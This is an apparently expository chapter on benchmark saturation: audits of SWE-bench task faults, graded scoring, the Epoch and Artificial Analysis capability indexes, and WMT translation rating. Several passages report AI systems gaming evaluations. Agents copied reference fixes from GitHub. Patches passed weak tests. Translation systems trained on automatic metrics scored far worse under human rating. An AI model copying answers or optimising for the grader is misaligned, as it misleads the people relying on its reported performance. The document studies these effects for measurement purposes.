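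Audits like these require a lot of skilled work. If five engineers review each of 286 tasks, they complete 1,430 reviews. Scale AI hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours resolving the flags on 200 tasks, or about two hours per task.

### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, and a model that solves only those scores 70%. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, so at least 75 of the passes were on broken tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, as the engineers counted, the minimum is 105.

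Some of these passes come from weak tests. In a Pro task from the software project flipt, the tests cover only the error handling of a new cache, and Dan and colleagues point out that a function that always returns "false" would pass. Agents can also pass strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) note in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that an agent that does so has guessed the unstated details, inferred them from the repository or recalled them from training.

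Agents with internet access can also look up the answer. While preparing the revised version, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark.

Models can score above a noise ceiling of 70% because they can pass broken tasks by luck, from memory or with an incomplete patch. Such passes also affect scores below the ceiling, so two models that score 60% and 65% may have solved the same number of sound tasks.

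### A higher count from an independent audit

Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, looked only for tests that reject some reasonable and correct patch. They found such tests in 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%), slightly more than the share in which OpenAI's engineers found faults of any kind. On Verified, they found them in 117 of 500 tasks (23%).

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and rated the task from 1 (the tests check what the description says) to 4 (the tests check how the author wrote the fix). A task counted as faulty if both models rated it 3 or higher. On tasks that earlier human audits had classified, the pair caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. On Pro, they caught only 78% of the faulty tasks, and false alarms couldn't be measured because there was no set of tasks known to be sound.

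The definition explains part of the difference from OpenAI's figure. Aggarwal and Hu told the models to flag a task if any reasonable patch would fail, even if most developers would write one that passes. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models also couldn't see the repository, whose conventions might have settled a detail that the description leaves open.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags on Verified by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that the flags identify a real fault, but the 61% includes some wrong patches. If every regraded pass counted, each of the 30 submissions would gain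 between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank.

Liu and colleagues doubt that faults explain why the leading systems perform alike on Verified. The ten best systems all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish between them. Before these systems existed, human annotators estimated that an engineer would need under 15 minutes for 49% of the 285 solved tasks, but for only 14% of the 51 failed ones. The shared failures therefore look like harder tasks. But Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solves. A task can be both hard and faulty, because a larger repair involves more decisions, and the tests may require a specific choice that the description leaves open.

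### Pass/fail marks and graded credit

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that much of the apparent saturation comes from the scoring. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that pass/fail marks carry too little information to separate similar systems and give no credit for exceeding the passing standard.

SWE-bench Verified shows the first weakness. In September 2026, its ten best systems were within 3.6 points of each other and formed one cluster, meaning that their scores didn't differ significantly. Systems next to each other in the ranking were at most 1.4 points apart, while the smallest gap that can be reliably detected is about 6.3 points. Stricter tests from another research team rejected 17.7% of the median system's passing patches, but the order of neighbouring systems was still noise after regrading.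 Regrading reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random did.

The dispute over Verified is partly about terminology. Dong and colleagues treat faulty tests as a measurement fault, while OpenAI counts them as task faults, but on either view the tests need to be improved.

The second weakness matters on tasks that produce a quantity, such as a running time or a contest score. Suppose an expert made a program 4 times faster, and a model passes if it matches the expert. A model that makes the program 64 times faster gets the same mark as one that only just passes. Dong and colleagues propose this score instead:

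$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

$G$ is 1 if the solution passes a validity check and 0 otherwise. $J$ is the measured quantity, $J_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline, which scores 0, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the human or expert reference. In the example, the baseline is the original speed and the reference is 4 times that speed. Doubling the speed scores 0.5, matching the expert scores 1, a 16-fold speedup scores 2, and a speedup of 64-fold or more scores 3.

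The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it has to be a function $f$ of the ratio $x = J/J_{\text{base}}$. And if a program becomes $x$ times faster and then $y$ times faster again, the scores for the two steps should add up, so $f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$. The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of $\log x$, and dividing by the logarithm of the reference ratio gives the reference a score of 1. The limit of 3 is a convention that keeps any single task from dominating the average. Without it, one task on the code-speed benchmark SWE-fficiency would account for a third of the total score, because the expert had made that program only 0.1% faster.

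The best evidence for the score comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Dong and colleagues divided its models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, and compared several ways of scoring the same runs:

| Scoring rule | Clusters among the ten best later models | Earlier models that score zero on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if the model matches the median human | 1 | 9% |
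| Pass if the model matches the contest winner | 2 | 89% |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 1 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 3 | 0% |

Raising the pass mark separates the newest models but not most of the older ones, because any single pass mark distinguishes only between models near that level. The log-ratio score works for both groups. With 40 contests, however, only the first two of the three clusters are reliable.

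Results on other benchmarks were less clear. Among the top ten models, graded credit raised the number of clusters from 2 to 3 on AlgoTune, which also measures code speed. It left the number at 4 on SWE-fficiency and lowered it from 4 to 3 on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests where pass/fail marks already separated the leaders. Graded credit seems to help mainly where many models have met the passing threshold.

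Dong and colleagues also ran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and recorded the quantities that its tests measure and then discard. Three of the models tied on pass/fail marks. On one task, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the code 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it only 1.3 times faster. Across all 13 tasks, graded scores separated just one more pair of models than pass/fail marks did, and that result was borderline with three attempts per task.

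SWE-bench can't easily adopt this remedy. Dong and colleagues sampled 30 Verified tasks and found none whose tests measure a quantity, although a sample that small could miss such tasks even if they made up about 10% of the benchmark. People usually file a bug report to get a fault fixed, and there is no natural scale for ranking working fixes.

### Harder tasks, cleaner tasks or finer scores

Removing or repairing faulty tasks makes a benchmark's scores more trustworthy but may leave it with little to measure. Scale AI's revised version of SWE-bench Pro keeps 642 tasks. Engineers repaired task descriptions by adding requirements that the tests already enforced. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original description nor the original fix, then wrote a solution from the new description, and the team kept the repair only if that solution passed the tests. The team also blocked internet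 access and graded every patch on a fresh copy of the code.

On this version, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Flaws in the benchmark had apparently caused most of the remaining failures on the old version, as with the agents on CORE-Bench in the previous section. Pro is now saturated for the best models, though it still separates weaker ones, which score as low as 87.2%. Dan and colleagues concede that the models may have memorised some fixes in training, which blocking the internet can't prevent.

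They also selected 51 hard tasks, which at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on these tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30, although the two are tied on the other 591 tasks. The hard tasks still don't separate the top four systems. Some of the spread may reflect bad luck in the runs used to select the tasks, and could shrink in a repeat.

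*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a cheaper step for tests already in use. Every leaderboard would publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would not separate the leaders, but it would show buyers which gaps disappear when the faulty tasks are removed.

A harder test gives the best models room to improve their scores again, but it takes much more human work to build. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. That is at least 6,000 hours, about 15 times what Scale AI's engineers needed to resolve the flags on SWE-bench Pro.

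FrontierCode also has a finer score that works for ordinary repairs. Maintainers wrote a rubric of weighted criteria for each task. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches earn points for qualities such as readable code and useful tests. Like the scheme of Dong and colleagues, this method checks validity first and then gives graded credit, but experts have to write a new rubric for each task.

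There is good reason to grade more than whether the tests pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench tasks. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. Even after this adjustment, the share of AI-written patches they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

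Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more essential criteria. Eight models that had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0, so the spread between the highest and lowest scores rose from 10.7 to 27.8 points. The gap between the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, grew only from 1.3 to 2.7 points. With 150 tasks, the size of the first version, the margin of error on such a gap could be as large as 11 points in an unpaired comparison. Repeated runs and a paired comparison would reduce it, but probably not enough to establish which of the two is better.

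Most of the evidence for the quality of the grading also comes from Cognition itself. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors compared with other benchmarks, but in one place they apply the figure to wrong patches that pass and in another to all grading errors. They keep the tasks private to prevent leaks, which also makes it difficult for outsiders to audit them as they did Pro.

Of the three remedies, cleaning should come first, since neither harder tasks nor graded credit helps if the tests reject correct work. Cleaning a task also takes far fewer hours than writing a new one. For tasks with a measurable result, graded credit can then keep a benchmark useful for longer with almost no extra work. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, it took one or two extra lines of code per task. For ordinary bug repairs, separating the best models requires new tasks or expert rubrics, and both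 need many hours of skilled work.

### What developers report now

Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports on leading models from seven developers and found that the last report to include SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026. In a typical report, only a third of the results for AI agents can be compared with those for the same developer's previous model, because the tests, their versions or the scaffolds have changed.

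FrontierCode 2.0 has become one of the main replacements for SWE-bench. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 49.1% on that test, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On another new test, FrontierSWE v2, the three scored 69.9%, 65.5% and 61.2%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon on FrontierCode, so the gap between those two doesn't reflect the models alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 among its headline results.

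Developers also report what each task costs, which can distinguish models with nearly equal scores. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per FrontierCode task at its High effort setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $12.82 at its Max setting for almost the same score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

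## Capability indexes: putting many tests on one scale

Developers change tests so often that two models released a year apart may have few scores in common. A capability index combines many tests into one number per model, so models can be compared even if they were given different tests. Epoch AI keeps saturated benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimates how hard each one is. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, replaces saturated benchmarks in its Intelligence Index with harder ones.

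### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

The ECI uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing and can compare students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Expected score rises with ability along an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100%, and a higher slope makes the steep part narrower. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty more sharply, but over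 a narrower range.

The statistical fit estimates each test's difficulty from the scores. If the same models score 90% on one test and 40% on another, the second must be harder. The fit can then compare an old model that took only the first test with a new one that took only the second. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the possible scores were missing. According to Epoch AI, the index now covers 41 benchmarks. Saturated benchmarks remain useful because they still tell older and weaker models apart.

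Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like the Arena ratings, which come from public votes, the scale has no maximum. When the index was new, Epoch AI found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete, in human working time.

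### Why easy items stop informing

Item response theory also shows how much a single item contributes. Let $p$ be the probability that a given model solves the item, and let $a$ be the item's discrimination, which plays the same role as a benchmark's slope. A small rise in ability increases $p$ at a rate of $a\,p(1-p)$, and the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is $p(1-p)$. The information in the answer is the squared rate divided by the variance:

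$$I = \frac{[a\,p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

For an item that a model solves half the time, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. At 99% it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much, and an item that the model solves 1% of the time is just as uninformative. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With $a = 1$, 100 items at 50% give a standard error of 0.2. About 2,500 items at 99% would be needed to match that.

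The same applies to whole benchmarks. Take two models with abilities of 169 and 174. The ECI formula predicts their scores, and the sample-size formula for an unpaired comparison gives the number of items needed to detect the gap with 80% power:

| Benchmark | Expected score at 169 | Expected score at 174 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 145.4, slope 0.21 (ARC-AGI) | 99.3% | 99.8% | 3,600 |
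| Difficulty 145.4, slope 0.08 (WeirdML) | 86.9% | 90.8% | 1,000 |
| Difficulty 169, slope 0.21 (hypothetical) | 50.0% | 74.1% | 60 |

*A benchmark is a sensor* (2026) describes the resulting choice for test makers. Questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive within a narrow range of capability, while varied questions widen that range but leave fewer questions at each level of difficulty. Adding questions at every level improves sensitivity across the range.

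### Adaptive testing

An item is most informative for models that solve it about half the time, so adaptive testing selects different items for weak and strong models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the difficulty and discrimination of every item from earlier models' answers. Each new model starts with the same item. After every answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that is most informative at that level, usually a harder one after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. The test stops after a fixed number of items or once the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough.

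The item estimates came from 102 models on a public leaderboard and covered six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Hofmann and colleagues then tested six other models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, each at 61 to 94 points in its training. They compared adaptive testing with randomly chosen items scored in two ways, by plain accuracy and by estimated ability.

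The first of three measures, rank distance, is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same skill. The second, fluctuation, is how much the results jump between one training stage and the next. The third is the correlation between training stage and measured performance, which falls when a test no longer registers improvement.

| Method | Rank distance (10 / 500 items) | Fluctuation (10 / 500 items) | Correlation with training (10 / 500 items) |
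|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 / 9.1 | 29.0 / 10.2 | 0.47 / 0.79 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 / 8.4 | 18.2 / 10.9 | 0.48 / 0.85 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 / 8.3 | 10.7 / 4.9 | 0.76 / 0.88 |

Fifty adaptive items did better on all three measures than 500 random items scored by accuracy. With 500 items, adaptive selection barely improved the ranks but more than halved the fluctuation. Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions, because an item with a wrong answer key tends to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

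Adaptive testing also delayed saturation. Over the last 30% of one mid-sized model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag stayed flat while its estimated ability kept rising. But detecting progress within one model's training is easier than separating two finished models at the frontier. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that items no earlier model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches those items, and the method can't rank them by difficulty until someone updates the estimates with stronger models' answers.

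*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests. The ECI can't use this rule, because the index is calculated from benchmark totals. Ho and colleagues chose totals because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks.

### How far the index separates the leading models

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, beating the previous high of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

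By then Epoch AI had changed its statistical method to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. The new method gives each model a range of plausible abilities. Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the model's ability if the method's assumptions hold. The method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, which was 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1.

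These two probabilities give a rough idea of which gaps matter. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in an earlier analysis, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If its score was still about 164 in November, the 99% probability corresponds to a gap of about 5 points. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra was the same size, so it was probably about as secure, unless the newer model's interval was much wider. By the same reasoning, the 72% probability corresponds to a gap of little more than 1 point, which is too small to settle the order.

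Scores also change after publication, since Epoch AI refits all models together whenever new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra had 166 in Lee's analysis, and its score rose by 3 points before Fable 5.2 overtook it. That rise is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

The new method also can't process a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% implies an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would imply 44. The effect on a model's index value is smaller because the fit balances each score against all the others, but the choice of 99.9% is arbitrary and will matter more as more benchmarks saturate. Tim H (2026) objects to the index's dependence on this choice in *Epoch's newly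 Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

A high rank doesn't mean a model is good enough for a particular job either. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

### Replacing saturated tests

The Artificial Analysis index assigns fixed weights to a small set of current tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond in September 2026 because the test was saturated. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* also lists MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench as retired.

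Version 5 followed on 27 October. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the index now has nine tests in four equally weighted areas: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It adds FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, and replaces Humanity's Last Exam with a revised set of 1,000 questions. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight, a majority for the first time.

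For CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the company started with 70 questions and dropped 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solved the 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and 78% on all 70. Dropping those questions widens the gap from 6 to 11 points, but the gap still represents the same four or five questions, so the evidence that Astra is better hasn't changed. The shorter test is cheaper to run but gives less information about weaker models.

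At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. A one-point lead is too small to rank the first two. FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt carry 40% of the weight but have 242 tasks in total. If each enters the index as a percentage score, sampling error on these three tests alone gives the gap a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, treating the two models' results as independent. Comparing the models task by task and repeating the runs would reduce the margin, but probably not to less than a point.

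Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65 points. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much.

Replacing tests keeps the best models from scoring near the maximum, but a 58 on version 5 is not equivalent to a 58 on version 4. Artificial Analysis therefore launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on a continuous scale, which is also the purpose of the ECI.

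### Different kinds of ability

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A buyer who wanted a coding model and went by the overall index would have chosen the weaker model at coding. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, 6 points higher than in software engineering, a gap three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1.

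Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their 2025 data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models tended the other way. They reply that one number still predicts most scores well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But those data include models of very different strength, which a single number can easily separate. Differences between skills matter more among the leading models, whose overall abilities are close. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with a single ability scale for all six of their benchmarks than with a separate scale for each.

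Epoch AI's remedy is to publish separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. A model qualifies for an index if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. These indexes are more relevant to a specific use, but noisier because they use fewer tests.

### The choice of tests

An index also depends on which tests its makers include. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 3 points in version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index and 12 points in version 5. Part of the increase may be a real difference that the easier tests had hidden, and part may come from the new mix of skills, but we can't tell from the total score how much each contributed. Six different models each lead at least one of the nine tests in version 5, so weighting the tests differently could change which model ranks first.

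The ECI estimates its weights from the data, but its scores still depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. They also suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and law. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on their test despite weak results in software engineering.

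Ho and colleagues reply that users can apply the method to benchmarks they trust, or give more weight to those closest to their own work. Epoch AI said in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks. That would be a useful way to check any narrow lead. If removing one or two benchmarks reverses the order of two models, the credible intervals understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated for a fixed set of tests.

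### Information at the top of the scale

Epoch AI's launch announcement called the ECI "saturation-proof". This is true of comparisons over time, since a saturated benchmark still measures older models and connects them to newer ones. It isn't true of the leading models if every benchmark in the index is too easy for them. Each benchmark then adds almost no information about those models, and the total stays small unless there are very many benchmarks. Epoch AI's rules reflect this by requiring a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI value.

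The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, but new tests are the most difficult to place on the scale. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores fall on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes the fit overestimate the tests' difficulty, and they report much wider uncertainty for these tests than for others. A model that does well on a test whose difficulty is overestimated gets too much credit until results from other strong models correct the estimate.

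Harder tests are also difficult to make. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can build meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

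## Machine translation: harder texts and side-by-side rating

Harder tests cost even more when people have to judge every output. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has held a yearly contest for translation systems since 2006, and its official ranking relies on human raters. By 2024, the best systems were scoring close to the maximum. The organisers chose harder texts for the 2025 contest, and for 2026 they planned to show raters several translations of a text side by side.

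### Marking errors and giving scores

WMT has two protocols for human rating. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation, label it minor or major, and assign it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A fixed formula turns the errors into penalty points, so a translation without marked errors scores 0 and all others score below 0.

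In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters also mark errors as minor or major but don't categorize them. They then score the whole segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. Because they have just marked the errors, their scores should be more consistent than scores based on first impressions. The 2025 contest used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated and MQM for the other two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

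In 2024, the best systems scored near the maximum on both scales. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* that the best system for each language scored 90 to 100 on almost every text. The top English-to-Spanish systems made barely any errors. The scores might also be high because raters overlook small flaws. The next section covers an experiment in which experts rated translations from 2024 again.

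### Predicting which texts are hard

Most ordinary text no longer challenges a good system. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of the latest translation model from the AI company Cohere already translated over 90% of the training documents without a major error. Test makers therefore have to search for difficult texts, but translating and rating thousands of candidates to find them would cost more than the contest itself.

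Proietti and colleagues instead predict difficulty from the source text alone. They define a text's difficulty for a given system and target language as the score human raters give the translation, so a lower score means a harder text. Their model, Sentinel-src, was trained to predict this score using ratings from earlier WMT contests. The texts it predicts to be hardest include the sports headline "City get a nice easy draw at home", where "City" is a football club and "draw" has several meanings. The single word "Washington" is among the easiest.

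The researchers tested the predictions by measuring how well they matched the order of the human scores in the 2024 contest, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Sentinel-src reached 0.182, compared with 0.121 for text length and 0.072 to 0.104 for two general language models used to estimate difficulty. Any method that gives each text a single difficulty score can reach at most 0.224, because different systems fail on different texts and a text that is hard to translate into Czech may be easy to translate into Japanese.

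In a simulation with the 2024 texts, Sentinel-src selected subsets with average scores almost as low as those of the best possible selection. Choosing the longest texts, or those that the language models rated hardest, was little better than choosing at random.

A test with lower average scores may not separate systems better, since they may all fail in the same way. Texts that the systems translate differently help to separate them. Proietti and colleagues suggest that Sentinel-src tends to select such texts, but the correlation between predicted difficulty and variety of wording was only about 0.09. The model also tends to select long texts, which take raters more time. Its predictions matched some systems' results better than others', so a filtered test could be unusually hard for one system and unusually easy for another, though those differences may be due to chance.

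### The harder texts of 2025

For the 2025 contest, the organisers used Sentinel-src to score every paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the hardest documents. They then removed garbled texts by hand. For speech, they started with about 2,700 videos per language, discarded 90%, and kept about a third of the rest after the manual check. They applied the filter only to news, social media and speech, because they had too few literary, educational and dialogue texts to choose from.

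They also had people rate only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations had the least wording in common. This avoids paying raters to score nearly identical translations, which would get similar scores.

The best systems had room to improve on these texts. In 9 of the 14 language pairs rated with ESA, the best machine system averaged below 90. For most texts, at least one system scored 90 or more, but no system did so consistently.

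The organisers did not filter the literary texts, so these can be compared with the filtered texts from the same year. For translations from English that raters scored with ESA, the top score averaged 94.5 for literature, 89.0 for social media, 87.5 for news and 82.8 for speech across the 11 target languages other than Maasai. The higher score for literature is consistent with the filter making the test harder, but the organisers also name other causes. The speech texts contained errors from automatic transcription, and literary translations may have scored too well because raters who look for errors can miss a flat style.

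Raters could identify a single best machine system in 11 of the 16 language pairs, and in nine of those it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other five pairs, the leading group contained two to five machine systems.

Further down the rankings, many systems remained close together. In English-to-Chinese translation, places 2 to 18 form one cluster, although their scores range from 88.2 to 75.7. Each system is statistically tied with some of its neighbours, and these ties link the whole group.

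Even first place in English to Chinese is less certain than it looks. Algharb, built on a 14-billion-parameter open model, scored 88.4 and the runner-up 88.2. WMT counts this difference as significant because it uses a paired test, which can detect a small but consistent advantage. But with a 5% threshold and many comparisons, some differences will be significant by chance. Inter-rater agreement for this language pair was also among the lowest, with a correlation of 0.23.

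It is unclear whether the harder texts led to smaller clusters than in 2024, because the organisers changed how they calculate the range of ranks each system could hold, seven of the 16 language pairs were new, and many of the systems were different.

A test can also be too hard, as English-to-Maasai translation shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 9.8 out of 100, a professional human translation scored 9.6, and raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.17. Most systems scored between 0.5 and 6, so ranking them has little practical meaning.

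### Automatic scores decide who gets rated

The 2025 contest had 60 systems, but the organisers could afford human ratings for only about 18 in each language pair. Raters completed about 106,000 ratings for the 14 pairs rated with ESA. At the average times that Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues list, this took about 2,100 hours. For English to Japanese, people rated 18 systems and a human translation, but not the other 25 systems. Rating every system in the same way would have roughly doubled the total time.

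To choose the 18 systems, the organisers calculated an automatic ranking called AutoRank. For most languages, it combined five measures, two from automated judges and three from smaller models trained to imitate human ratings. The organisers first selected the eight best systems in the constrained category, which is for open models with at most 20 billion parameters, then filled the other places with the best of the remaining systems. Systems that weren't selected kept their automatic rank as their official result.

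Automatic scores can mislead because developers can train their systems on the same kinds of measures. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) published the automatic results before the human ones, and warned that these results might favour systems that generate many translations and keep the one with the best automatic score.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Under human rating, it didn't finish alone in first place for any pair. It was still in the leading group for three pairs and the best constrained system in ten, but it fell to eighth for English to Japanese. Its developers had trained it with rewards from an automated judge and from a larger version of one of the models in AutoRank. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues think this may explain the difference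 between the two rankings, and they saw similar drops for other systems that used such scores in training or to select translations.

The most extreme failure was in Egyptian Arabic:

| System | AutoRank (1 is best) | Human score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
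| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |

Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Human raters penalised this heavily, but measures that don't check the target language can miss it. Cohere's Command A ranked second among the machine systems under human rating but 15th by automatic score among the 18 that people rated. If its automatic score had been slightly worse, people might not have rated it, and its official rank would have been far too low.

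AutoRank spread the systems over a wide scale, so it appeared to separate them well, but a clear gap is useful only if the better system ranks higher. Adding more texts would have made these automatic ranks more precise but not more accurate, because the error came from the measures. A later section covers other biases of automated judges.

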